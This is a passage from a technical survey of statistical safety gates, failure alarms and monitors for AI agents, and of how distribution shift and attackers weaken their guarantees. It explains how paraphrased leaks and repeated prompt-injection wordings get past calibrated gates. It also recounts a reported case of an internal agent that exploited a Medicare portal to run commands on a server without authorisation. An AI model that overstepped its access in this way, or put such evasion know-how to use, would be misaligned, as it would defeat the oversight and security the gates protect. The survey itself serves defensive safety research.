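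Rahman and colleagues address this by setting a separate threshold and budget for each role. With a 1% budget for targets, this kept the average violation rate between 0% and 0.3% for six language models. However, the agents lost much of their usefulness, and the score in this test used the attacker's own text, which a deployed detector would not have. Credentials were too rare to calibrate on their own, with at most 22 examples per calibration set. Such roles are pooled with other rare, high-risk ones, so the guarantee covers only the pool as a whole, and a single role can again exceed the budget if the others stay below it.

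The rate also depends on how common attacks are, since arguments that nobody attacked count toward the average. In the benchmarks, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of the target arguments. If they targeted only 1% in deployment, the system would meet a 1% budget even if every attack succeeded. Rahman and colleagues therefore also offer a version that calibrates only on attacked arguments.

CARB's ledger has a similar weakness, because its loss is 1 for any event. The events within a 5% budget could all be emptied bank accounts, or all be unwanted chat messages. An engineer can fix this by giving each type of event its own budget, finding the threshold that each budget allows, and using the lowest one. Lowering the threshold never adds an event, so every budget holds, but the agent stops more often.

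### What the ledger can miss

CARB's theorem assumes the ledger's entries are correct, and Yu and colleagues did not have them independently audited. If a ledger misses a share m of the harmful episodes that get past the gate, the true harm rate can reach α/(1−m). With a 5% budget, missing a fifth of them raises the limit to 6.25%, and missing half raises it to 10%. A team can estimate m by having people review a sample of episodes with no recorded event. The same caution applies when a model does the labeling. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026), for example, certifies single responses against a guardrail model's own score.

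The gate and the ledger may also miss the same leaks. In one of their constructed tests, Yu and colleagues removed the identifiers that tied an email to an earlier private read and altered the text so that it no longer matched. G-CARB then failed to detect any of the leaks, and harm returned to the level seen without a gate. The researchers could see this only because they knew from the test's design which episodes were leaks. In AgentDojo, the ledger detects private data leaving the system by searching for an exact planted marker, so an agent that paraphrased a private file could get past the gate without leaving an entry in the ledger.

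Stopping the agent has to be harmless too. An agent that replaces a company's payroll records may delete the old file in one step and upload the new one in the next. If the gate stops it between those steps, nobody gets paid. Counting that interruption as a harm would break the method, because a looser threshold would let the upload through and remove the harm. The loss would then fall as λ rises, which the risk-control rule doesn't allow. Yu and colleagues did not study what happens after the gate hands over.

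A real breach shows how hard it is to write a complete ledger in advance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Early on June 19, 2026, after failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, the agent turned to a Medicare statistics portal. It found a way to run instructions on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

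*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Most people would want a harm ledger to include the breach, but the AgentDojo ledger would count it as an episode without harm. The ledger records a security event only when the agent follows an instruction that an attacker has planted, and nothing in the published account suggests that anyone planted one. Its privacy category covers marked private data going out, whereas this agent was bringing data in.

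Yu and colleagues wrote their rules for a benchmark about planted instructions, so this is not a flaw in their experiment. Another team could now easily add "runs commands on a server without permission" to its list, but a team listing the possible harms of an agent that researches health spending might well have stopped at wrong figures and leaked documents.

Labels can also arrive too late. Information Age reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by August 12, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If a team had calibrated a gate in July on logs from June, even a ledger with the right category would probably have listed this episode as harmless, because nobody had noticed the breach yet.

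The agent's first, unsuccessful attempt might have been the more useful event to record. The AgentDojo ledger leaves out failed calls because they do no damage. A ledger that included all attempts to get around access controls, successful or not, would have had an entry before the agent reached the Medicare portal. Failed attempts are also probably more common than successful ones, so recording them would give an engineer more cases to calibrate on.

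## Do calibrated alarms catch failing runs?

An alarm for a robot or agent scores each run as it unfolds and goes off when the run looks likely to fail. Designers usually set the alarm's threshold using only successful runs, so the guarantee limits how often the alarm interrupts a run that would have succeeded, but not how many failing runs it misses. A gate calibrated on recorded harm, by contrast, limits how often harm gets through.

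### False alarms and missed failures

The false alarm rate is the share of successful runs that set off the alarm, and the miss rate is the share of failing runs that don't. A detector that never fires has a false alarm rate of zero, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-valuator*, so it meets any false alarm target but misses every failure. A detector that fires at random on 5% of runs meets a 5% target and catches 5% of failures.

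Designers rely on successful runs because failures are hard to collect. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, explain that provoking failures can endanger a robot and its surroundings, and that robots can fail in too many ways to record. They prove a limit on false alarms for their detector, FIPER, and note that a similar result for failures would require failure data.

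A detector with a 5% false alarm rate can also raise mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs fail and the detector catches 80% of them. It raises 80 correct alarms and 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 successful runs), so 86% of its alarms are false. People may stop checking such alarms, just as they stop reading approval prompts.

### A threshold that changes during the run

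*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) describes a failure detector for robot models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. A small network computes a failure score from the model's internal activations at each moment. In one version the score is a running total, so it rises even when the robot is doing well. A fixed threshold low enough to catch early trouble would therefore cause many false alarms later.

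Functional conformal prediction calibrates a whole curve instead of a single number. A common version works as follows:

1. From one group of successful runs, compute the average score μₜ at each time t and its typical spread sₜ.
2. For each of n other successful runs, find how far the score rises above the average at its worst moment, measured in spreads. This is the maximum of (score − μₜ)/sₜ over the run.
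3. Let k be the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest of these n numbers.
4. In a new run, sound the alarm the first time the score exceeds μₜ + k·sₜ.

Suppose k is 3. Early in the run, with an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.05, the threshold is 0.35. Later, with an average of 0.5 and a spread of 0.1, it is 0.8. A score of 0.6 would set off the alarm early in the run but not later.

The proof uses the rank argument again, with one number per run, and does not involve failing runs. If a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, then with probability at least 1−α the alarm never goes off during that run.

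### Robot detectors on new tasks

Researchers often measure a detector by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing gives 50%. Gu and colleagues tested SAFE with a real robot arm on 13 tasks, recording 30 successes and 30 failures for each. The AUC was 86.8% on tasks the detector had seen in training but 64.2% on new ones. In simulation the drop was smaller, from 81.4% to 78.0% on average.

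On new tasks, SAFE exceeded even the limit on false alarms in three of five test settings. The new tasks were not exchangeable with the calibration tasks, so the theorem did not apply.

These tests can also make a detector look better than it is. The LIBERO simulator ends a run as soon as the robot completes the task, while a failing run continues to the time limit. A detector that only counted seconds could therefore separate successful runs from failing ones perfectly. Gu and colleagues avoided this in their AUC figures by cutting all runs of a task to the same length.

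Another weakness is that SAFE's training labels treat every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the part where the robot was still doing well. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) first trains the detector on rough signs of trouble, such as frozen or erratic movements, and then on a small share of runs in which people marked the moment when things went wrong. The table shows AUCs for whole runs in LIBERO, using the better of two network types for each detector.

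| Robot model | SAFE, seen tasks | FailureSpot, seen tasks | SAFE, new tasks | FailureSpot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀ | 78.4% | 86.2% | 67.7% | 81.8% |
| π₀-FAST | 83.1% | 90.8% | 73.4% | 82.6% |
| OpenVLA | 61.9% | 61.4% | 57.2% | 56.1% |

FailureSpot is a clear improvement for two of the models, but for OpenVLA both detectors do little better than guessing. Ma and colleagues suggest this is because OpenVLA plans only one movement at a time, so the detector can't check whether successive plans agree.

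At the setting with the highest accuracy on new tasks, FailureSpot's average alarm time was earlier than the average start of failure. This is encouraging, but premature alarms in some runs could offset late ones in the average.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE with clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions, then added runs with such changes to the training and calibration data. For π₀ on a real robot, this raised the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 0.41 to 0.54. But an alarm that always sounded would have scored 0.73, because more than half of the test runs failed. For π₀-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81 and the constant alarm 0.77. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the added runs don't restore the formal guarantee.

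An alarm's sensitivity also depends heavily on how its designers set the threshold. FIPER computes one score for how unfamiliar the robot's observations are and another for how much its possible next movements vary. Römer and colleagues compared several ways of combining the two scores and averaged the results over five tasks. They measured the time to alarm as a share of the time limit, counting only the failures that the alarm caught.

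| Alarm sounds when | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Time to alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores are high | Conformal curve | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Both scores are high | Separate threshold for each moment | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Either score is high | Conformal curve | 98% | 82% | 8% |

Separate thresholds limit false alarms at each moment but not over the whole run, so the detector in the second row has no whole-run guarantee. The detector in the first row has one in theory, but its false alarm rate was 16%, well above the targets of 1% to 10%. The tests included successful runs under changed conditions, and the two real-robot tasks had only ten calibration runs each. By the rank argument, ten runs can't guarantee a rate below 1/11, or about 9%.

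### A bet against the run

E-valuator, designed for language-model agents, uses a test that an observer can check after every step without knowing how long the run will last. The idea comes from betting. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on repeated coin flips. Each head multiplies the money by 1.5 and each tail by 0.5. If the coin is fair, the average multiplier is 1, so the expected amount stays at $1 however long the game lasts.

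The chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, a bound known as Ville's inequality. If the chance were higher, a gambler who stopped at $20 would expect to end up with more than $1, which is impossible in a fair game. If the coin actually lands heads 75% of the time, the money reaches $20 after about two dozen tosses on average.

The multipliers come from comparing two explanations of each toss. A head is 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 times as likely with the biased coin as with the fair one, and a tail is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 times as likely. E-valuator makes the same comparison for the scores that a verifier, a model that rates the agent's progress, gives after each step:

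Mₜ = p(scores up to step t | the run fails) / p(scores up to step t | the run succeeds).

In a successful run, Mₜ behaves like a gambler's money in bets on a fair coin, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the alarm sounds when the scores so far are 20 times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one. The bound holds however the scores depend on one another.

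Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate their ratio. By Bayes' rule, the ratio equals the odds of failure given the scores, divided by the odds of failure before seeing any scores. If 20% of runs fail, the initial odds are 1 to 4. If a classifier then estimates an 80% chance of failure, the odds become 4 to 1 and the ratio is 16, just short of the threshold for α = 5%.

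Ville's inequality doesn't cover estimated ratios, so the main version of E-valuator records the highest ratio in each successful calibration run and sets the threshold from those values, with a margin in case the calibration set is unlucky. With the researchers' settings, a 10% limit on false alarms requires at least 49 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and E-valuator never raises an alarm.

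### E-valuator on agent tasks

The table shows results on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with α = 40%.

| Method | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, uncalibrated | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the other method that kept false alarms below 40%. But 40% is a very loose limit, and E-valuator still missed 22% of failures.

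An early alarm also saves computation. On MATH problems, stopping runs at E-valuator's alarm reduced the text the model generated by 16%. But it reduced the share of problems solved from 57% to 49%, because false alarms ended runs that would have succeeded.

In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (July 2026), Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which sounds an alarm the first time the verifier's score drops below a fixed threshold. They set that threshold by conformal risk control or a stricter variant. On MATH, the simple monitor was competitive at catching wrong solutions and caught them earlier, about halfway through. E-valuator with the 1/α threshold exceeded false alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models, which shows that errors in the estimated ratio matter in practice.

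Sadhuka and colleagues had found the opposite on MATH, where E-valuator stopped failing runs sooner than a calibrated threshold on the verifier's score. The two studies used different models and verifiers. Schirmer and colleagues also averaged each monitor's delay only over the failures it caught, which favors a monitor that catches only obvious failures.

The choice of verifier mattered more than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all unsafe outputs in the FineHarm dataset when they used a verifier trained to spot harmful text as a model writes it. When they used Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, they caught fewer than 80% of successful attacks in conversations where people tried to provoke harmful answers. On MATH, with a false alarm limit of about 30%, they caught over 90% of wrong solutions using a specialized verifier and about half using the model's own token probabilities.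 All these monitors kept false alarms within the limit, so the guarantee alone doesn't show how many failures a monitor will catch.

### What a limit on missed failures needs

To limit misses, an engineer has to calibrate on failing runs. Schirmer and colleagues do this with conformal risk control, choosing the least sensitive threshold that keeps misses within the limit. With 99 failing runs and α = 5%, the monitor may miss at most four of those runs. If future failures are exchangeable with the calibration failures, the monitor will miss at most 5% of future failures on average. This guarantee doesn't limit false alarms, since an alarm that always sounds would satisfy it.

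In the MATH test, the miss rate stayed within the limit, but strict limits led to many false alarms. Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, had more false alarms than a Mistral model that solved 26%. A stronger model's rare mistakes may be harder to distinguish from correct work.

The failures used for calibration must also resemble future ones. An engineer who creates them by telling an agent to make mistakes may get errors that are easier to spot than natural ones. The alarm would then miss more real failures than intended, even if the threshold was calculated correctly.

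The alarm must also sound before the damage, but the usual miss rate counts a failure as caught even if the alarm comes afterward. An engineer can fix this as CARB does, by counting any harm before the alarm as a miss. Conformal risk control still applies, because a more sensitive threshold never delays an alarm.

Some harms may come without warning. If 10% of failing runs look exactly like successful ones until the harmful action, a monitor that may miss or catch too late only 5% of failing runs must stop at least half of these lookalikes in time. It would then also stop about half of all successful runs.

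Sadhuka and colleagues also mention swapping the two hypotheses in E-valuator. The null hypothesis is then that a run will fail, and the test clears the run once the evidence for success is strong enough. With exact probabilities and a threshold of 1/α, it clears at most a fraction α of failing runs. But a run that is never cleared counts as flagged only when it ends. To prevent harm, the agent would have to put off irreversible actions until the test clears the run, and some tasks require such actions early.

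### Finding the decisive mistake

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (Feng, Sui and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding where a failed run went wrong. The method returns an unbroken span of steps that contains, with a chosen probability, the decisive error, defined as the earliest error from which the system can't recover. An unbroken span is easier to inspect than scattered steps, and its first step is a natural place to restart.

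A language model first rates how likely each step is to be the decisive error. The version that keeps the beginning of a run computes each calibration run's nonconformity score by adding the ratings from the first step through the labeled error and dividing the sum by the number of steps. The threshold is the usual conformal quantile of these scores. For a new failed run, the method keeps the longest beginning whose score is at or below the threshold.

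Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and an eight-step run has the ratings 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2. The span starts at step 1 and extends as long as its ratings add up to at most 8 × 0.15 = 1.2. The first four add up to 1.0 and the first five to 1.3, so the span is steps 1 to 4. The decisive error lies in the span exactly when its score is at or below the threshold, so the rank argument gives coverage of at least 1−α. Other versions keep a span at the end of the run, or the overlap between a span from the start and one from the end.

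On Who&When, a collection of 184 real failed runs with human-labeled errors, the best version removed 31% of the steps at 80% coverage, so an engineer would still have to read the other 69%. The method worked better on math problems where the researchers had planted errors early in the runs. There, it used ratings from GPT-4o-mini to remove 64% to 71% of the steps.

Those ratings were hardly better than guesses, and a much better rater removed about as many steps. Feng and colleagues see this as an advantage because the method works without a good rater. But the similar result also suggests that the spans depend mostly on where errors usually occur, and less on what happened in the particular run.

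The researchers also restarted failed runs from the first step of the span, giving the agents a record of the failed attempt. On three groups of math problems, this solved 77%, 68% and 75% of the tasks, compared with 76%, 67% and 71% when restarting from the single most suspicious step. These differences were within the margin of error.

The method assumes that each failed run has one decisive error and that someone already knows the run failed. If an alarm selects the runs for analysis, the calibration set should contain failures that the same alarm caught, since these may differ from the ones it missed. Restarting an agent also doesn't undo an email it has already sent.

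## What if the tasks, the tools or the agent change after calibration?

Every guarantee described so far assumes that deployment resembles calibration. Distribution shift, meaning any difference between the two, can have three causes. The agent's environment may change, for example when it gets new users, tools or documents. The agent itself may change because someone installs a new model or rewrites the prompt. The safeguard can also cause a shift, since an agent that has to ask, retry or stop takes a different path from one that runs without interruption.

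### Small changes with large effects

Coverage can fall or rise when conditions change after calibration. It fell in earlier tests, such as those of ENCP in unseen buildings and the intrusion detector on other traffic. *Green SARC* (2026), which describes a system for limiting AI agents' costs and carbon emissions, applied a threshold calibrated on short conversations to long ones. Coverage was 98.8% instead of the intended 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) point out in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* that nobody can tell in advance which way coverage will move without assuming more about the data.

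Even a new mix of familiar tasks can break a guarantee. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested a rule that lets a model answer only when its uncertainty is below a calibrated threshold. When they changed the proportion of questions from each group, the rule exceeded its error budget in up to 47% of trials. In another test, they changed the prompt but kept the old threshold, and the error rate was 20.3% against a budget of 10%. Recalibrating with the new prompt reduced it to 6.7%.

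The agent can also change while its model and prompt stay the same. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, varied only the temperature, which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme, and the quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory. They ran eight small models on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, at a low temperature and with strong quantization. Against a target of 90%, coverage averaged 90.2% when they calibrated with the same settings and 63.9% when they calibrated with other settings, with a worst case of 50.8%.

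For example, suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.10, and the second is correct. With a cut-off of 0.20, the prediction set includes the correct option. Halving the temperature squares each probability and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The correct option's probability falls to 0.16, so the set leaves it out.

The effect varied widely between models and datasets, and sometimes coverage rose. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested one remedy, calibrating separately for each setting and using the highest threshold. This protects coverage in all of those settings but makes the prediction sets larger.

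### How much coverage a shift can cost

The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

d(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

The total variation distance between the calibration and deployment distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never produce the same case. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses an equivalent definition. If draws from the two distributions are paired so that they match as often as possible, the distance is the share of pairs that still differ. At a distance of 0.03, replacing 3 in 100 calibration episodes could produce a typical set of deployment episodes.

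Now let P be the distribution of calibration episodes and Q that of deployment episodes, and take any calibration set and its threshold. "The new episode is covered" is an event like any other, so its probability under Q is at most d(P, Q) lower than under P. Averaging over calibration sets gives

coverage in deployment ≥ 1 − α − d(P, Q).

With a 90% target and a distance of 0.03, coverage is at least 87%. The same reasoning applies to any loss between 0 and 1, so a gate with a 5% harm budget could allow harm in up to 8% of episodes.

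This argument requires the new episode to be independent of the calibration set. Barber and colleagues proved a bound that holds for any form of dependence. For each calibration case, they measure the distance between the whole dataset and a copy with that case and the new one swapped, then subtract the average distance from 1−α. With independent cases, the amount subtracted can be as large as 2d, because each swap changes two positions.

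A change after calibration can lower coverage only if it changes the distribution of the scores. A tool's output can therefore change completely without any loss of coverage if the scores keep the same distribution. In the temperature test, the questions stayed the same but average coverage was 26 percentage points below the target, so the distance between the score distributions must have averaged at least 0.26.

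Engineers seldom know how far the deployment distribution is from the calibration distribution. Estimating this distance for the scores takes labeled episodes from deployment, and an engineer with enough of those can recalibrate instead.

### Small differences over many steps

Compare a run under calibration conditions with a run under deployment conditions. Suppose that, after any identical history, the distributions of the next step are at most d apart. Pair the two runs so that they stay identical for as long as possible. At each step they separate with probability at most d, so they are still identical after T steps with probability at least (1−d)ᵀ. The distance between whole episodes is therefore at most

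1 − (1−d)ᵀ ≤ T·d.

With a 1% difference per step over 50 steps, the simple sum on the right allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points. The exact expression allows up to 39.5 points, which would reduce a 90% guarantee to about 50%.

This worst case can occur. Suppose a tool starts returning an unfamiliar error message in 1% of calls. Nearly 40% of episodes with 50 calls will contain the message. The agent will go wrong in all of those episodes if it can't handle the message, but coverage won't fall if it can.

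Other changes build up much more slowly. If a search's success rate rises from 50% to 51%, the distance per step is 1%. Over 50 independent searches the distance is only about 6%, because the number of successes already varied a lot from run to run. Someone who knows only the distance per step has to allow for the worst case, so keeping the possible loss below five points over 50 steps requires a distance of about 0.1% per step.

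### What the remedies have to know

Reweighted calibration gives more weight to cases that are more common in deployment than in calibration. If payment tasks make up 10% of the calibration set but 30% of deployment, each payment task gets a weight of 3 and every other task a weight of 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). The threshold is then a quantile of the weighted scores. These weights are likelihood ratios, and Aolaritei and colleagues note that the method depends on estimating them accurately. That is easy for payment tasks, which can be counted, but it is hard to estimate how much more likely a particular paragraph of instructions has become. The method also assumes that the same task still leads to the same outcomes, which a new model can change. Reweighting also can't correct for a kind of task that never appeared in calibration.

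Barber and colleagues use weights that the engineer fixes beforehand, such as making each case count 1% less than the one after it. Angelopoulos and colleagues also suggest higher weights for recent data. Fixed weights require no likelihood ratios, but coverage can still fall by a weighted average of the unknown distances. Decaying weights also limit how much data is useful. With a 1% decay, all past cases together never count for more than 99 cases at full weight, so any coverage target above 99% forces the set to include everything.

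A robust threshold includes a margin for a shift of limited size. Aolaritei and colleagues describe a shift by two numbers, how far typical cases may move and what share of cases may change arbitrarily. If scores may rise by up to 0.05 and another 3% of cases may be completely different, an engineer with a 90% target can calibrate at a 7% error rate instead of 10% and add 0.05 to the threshold. But someone has to supply both numbers. In the 50-step example above, the share of changed episodes could be 39.5%, far more than the permitted error, so the set would have to include every option.

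Online adaptation doesn't need to know anything about the shift. After each case, the program adjusts its working error rate:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 10% and γ = 0.02, a miss lowers the working rate by 1.8 percentage points, which makes the sets larger, and a covered case raises it by 0.2 points. In the *Green SARC* test, this method with the same γ brought coverage on long conversations back to 90.0%.

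But it controls only the long-run average. The working rate can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, because below 0 the set includes everything and never misses, and above 1 it is empty and always misses. So the adjustments must nearly cancel out over time. Starting from a working rate of 10%, the average miss rate over N cases is within 46/N of the target, which is 4.6 percentage points after 1,000 cases.

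A guarantee about the average over many episodes doesn't cover the next one. A program that includes every option in nine episodes and none in the tenth still meets a 90% target. The program also needs feedback after each episode on whether it made an error. If nobody notices a harm, the program counts the episode as a success and becomes less cautious.

### Limiting how far a new policy departs from a trusted one

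When an engineer updates an agent, the size of the shift may be computable, because both versions assign known probabilities to their actions. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, build on this in a method they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. The method starts from a trusted policy π₀, whose expected loss is known to be within the budget α, and a new policy π₁ that should perform better but may be unsafe. The deployed policy gives each action a probability proportional to

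min(π₁(a), β·π₀(a)).

Here is an invented example with β = 2.

| Action | Trusted policy | New policy | After the cap | Deployed policy | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 1% |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 4% |
| C | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 30% |

The cap affects only action C, and dividing the capped values by their total, 0.60, gives the deployed probabilities. Expected harm is 3.2% for the trusted policy, 16.4% for the new one and 7.3% for the deployed one. A very small β reproduces the trusted policy, and a β of 10 or more gives the new one. To run the deployed policy, the program draws an action from the new policy, always accepting A or B and accepting C with probability one in five. If it rejects C, it draws again.

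The engineer doesn't know the chances of harm in the last column, so the program has to choose β from the trusted policy's logged actions and their losses. It weights each loss by the action's deployed probability divided by its trusted probability. This ratio is about 0.5 for A, 2 for B and 3.3 for C. The weighted average loss estimates the risk of a policy that nobody has run yet. As in ordinary risk control, the program adds an allowance for the new case.

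The search starts with a small β and raises it until the estimated risk first exceeds α, so a policy can be chosen only if every more cautious candidate also passes. Without this requirement, choosing the least cautious policy that looks safe would favor policies whose risk was underestimated by chance.

The guarantee for the chosen β is

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α)·ε,

where B is the largest possible loss. The number ε measures stability: it is the average relative change in β when one case in the data replaces another. For α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 2%, the bound is 11.8%. The loss doesn't have to move in one direction as β rises, which ordinary risk control requires.

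Prinster and colleagues ran three main experiments. One, on medical questions, tested a related rule for filtering claims, with no change of policy. The rule kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. In another, a program chose which data points to learn from, and some were off limits. Policy control kept violations at the 20% target on three datasets while the model's predictions improved, in some cases more than they did without control.

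The third experiment used a small language model to design sequences in a simulation of molecular engineering. Without control, more than 80% of its designs soon broke the rules. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results by wasting fewer attempts, but limits that loose would be useless for preventing serious harm. None of the experiments involved an agent using tools.

The guarantee holds on average over situations and calibration data, and it assumes the situations don't change. It therefore covers a new model on the old tasks, but not new tasks. The program also needs the probability of each action under both policies, which the provider of a closed model may not reveal. The theorem assumes exact weights, which require a sum over every possible ordering of the data, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

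Changes to the agent's policy are also harder to correct for when episodes are long. If the world responds to actions as before, its part of an episode's probability is the same under both policies, so the ratio for the episode is the product of the ratios for its actions. If an engineer treats a 50-step episode as one action and lets its probability at most double, the agent can make the actions in that episode only about 1.4% more likely per step on average, since 1.014⁵⁰ is about 2. A higher limit lets a few logged episodes dominate the estimate.

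A guarantee on average risk also allows some calibration sets to lead to a high-risk policy. If half of all calibration sets led to policies with no risk and half to policies with 20% risk, the average would be 10%. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the probability that the chosen policy's risk exceeds α. Its method estimates the risk of every candidate policy, adds a margin for the largest underestimate among them, and deploys only a candidate whose estimate plus margin is within α. Setting a separate margin for each candidate wouldn't be enough, because the chances of a serious underestimate can add up over candidates, just as failures can add up over steps.

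The method kept risk at the target in tests that included safe question answering and filtering medical claims. But the guarantee holds only asymptotically, in the limit of many rounds, so it gives no firm bound for the first deployments. Guo and colleagues also replace the exact weights with a faster approximation, whose error was small in their tests.

### When the safeguard changes the data

A safeguard can invalidate its own calibration. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a system must keep its position x above zero. In the controller's model, a command u moves the system at velocity u, but the real velocity is −(1+x)u, in the opposite direction. All the calibration runs used the same negative command, which moved the system away from zero, so every run was safe. The model's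 error in those runs determined the calibrated safety margin r.

When the system reaches zero, a controller that uses this margin gives a command of at least r because the model predicts that this will move the system to safety, but the command pushes it over the edge. The model's error at that point is at least 2r, twice the margin. The error can exceed the margin because no calibration run included such a command.

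Other people and machines can react to the safeguard too. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) simulates a car that plans a route past a pedestrian, who moves away from it. The planner's prediction ignores this reaction, so the calibrated radius around the predicted path has to allow for it. When the radius was calibrated only once, with a 90% target, coverage of the pedestrian's path fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating after each change of plan also failed in the early rounds, because each radius was calibrated on reactions to the previous plan.

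Their remedy adds a term to the newly calibrated radius q:

next radius = q + b × (size of the change in plan).

The constant b is an upper limit on how strongly the pedestrian's path can respond to the car's plan, and it depends on the length of the route. With this term included, coverage stayed at the target. The method requires a known value of b and a starting radius already known to be safe. For an agent that writes emails, nobody has a formula for how much a colleague's reply changes when the agent words a request differently.

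Low coverage doesn't always lead to accidents, and very high coverage can hinder an agent. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) simulated vehicles that avoid one another. With two vehicles and a permitted miss rate of 15%, one-time calibration missed 0.3% of positions, and the vehicle was so cautious that it sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles and a permitted rate of 10%, one-time calibration missed 40.4% of positions, but collisions occurred in only 2.3% of runs.

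Binny and Dixit used the same total number of runs for four rounds of recalibration. This reduced the miss rate with three vehicles to 11.0%, or to 7.1% when they also retrained the predictor each time. They prove that the margins converge over such rounds if each change in the margin leads to a smaller change in the next. But when they continued the three-vehicle test without retraining, the margins started to change again.

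A team can use the same procedure for an agent whose gate makes it retry. The team collects episodes using the current threshold, recalibrates, and repeats until the threshold stops changing. Until then, each new threshold is calibrated on episodes from an agent that used the previous one.

### Inputs that someone chooses to get past the threshold

Exchangeability fails when an attacker who has studied the system uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions for the agent to read. An attacker who can test different wordings keeps trying until one scores below the threshold, so the new case's score is no longer equally likely to hold any rank.

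Suppose a gate misses 5% of the attacks in its calibration set. An attacker who tries 50 wordings, each with an independent 5% chance of getting through, has a 92% chance of finding at least one that works, and can then reuse it every time. The miss rate in deployment may therefore approach 100% even though the engineer calculated the threshold correctly. The distance between the calibration and deployment distributions can be close to 1, and the coverage bound then guarantees nothing. The false claims that Chen and colleagues inserted into model responses were a milder test, since nobody selected them for getting past the filter.

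Reweighting can't correct for an attacker who responds to the threshold, because the attacker's choices change whenever the threshold does. The average guarantee of online adaptation still holds, since its proof covers any sequence of cases, including one that an attacker picks. But an attacker can concentrate the permitted misses in the episodes that involve large payments.

Robust methods protect against an attacker who can make only small changes, such as slightly altering an image's pixels, and Aolaritei and colleagues note that these methods tend to be overly conservative. Text has no comparable limit, because one added sentence can reverse what an agent does.

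Calibrating on a fixed collection of attacks, such as the one in AgentDojo, limits harm from attacks like those in it. A team can make the collection more realistic by having testers attack the finished gate and recalibrating on the results, but the next attacker can then study the new threshold. Removing an agent's access to payments when a task doesn't need it blocks the payment whatever score the attacker's text gets.

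## How rare a harm can calibration data rule out?

Even if nothing changes after calibration, the number of calibration episodes limits how low a harm rate a team can certify. A bank might want fewer than one wrongful payment per million episodes, but it can't certify that rate from a few thousand episodes, even if none of them contained a wrongful payment.

### The smallest rate that n episodes can certify

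The lowest α that conformal risk control can certify is 1/(n+1), because its rule counts the new episode as harmful even when every calibration episode is clean. The CARB tests used 492 calibration episodes, so their lowest possible α was 1/493, or about 0.2%. Yu and colleagues point out that, for a lower α, the only option with a known loss of zero is to stop the agent before its first action.

An engineer can reach the floor of 1/(n+1) only with a threshold at which none of the n episodes contains recorded harm. A single harmful episode doubles the lowest possible α to 2/(n+1). A stricter gate can always remove the last harmful episode, but it also stops the agent more often, and CARB's gate already stopped Qwen3 in 99% of episodes at a 5% budget.

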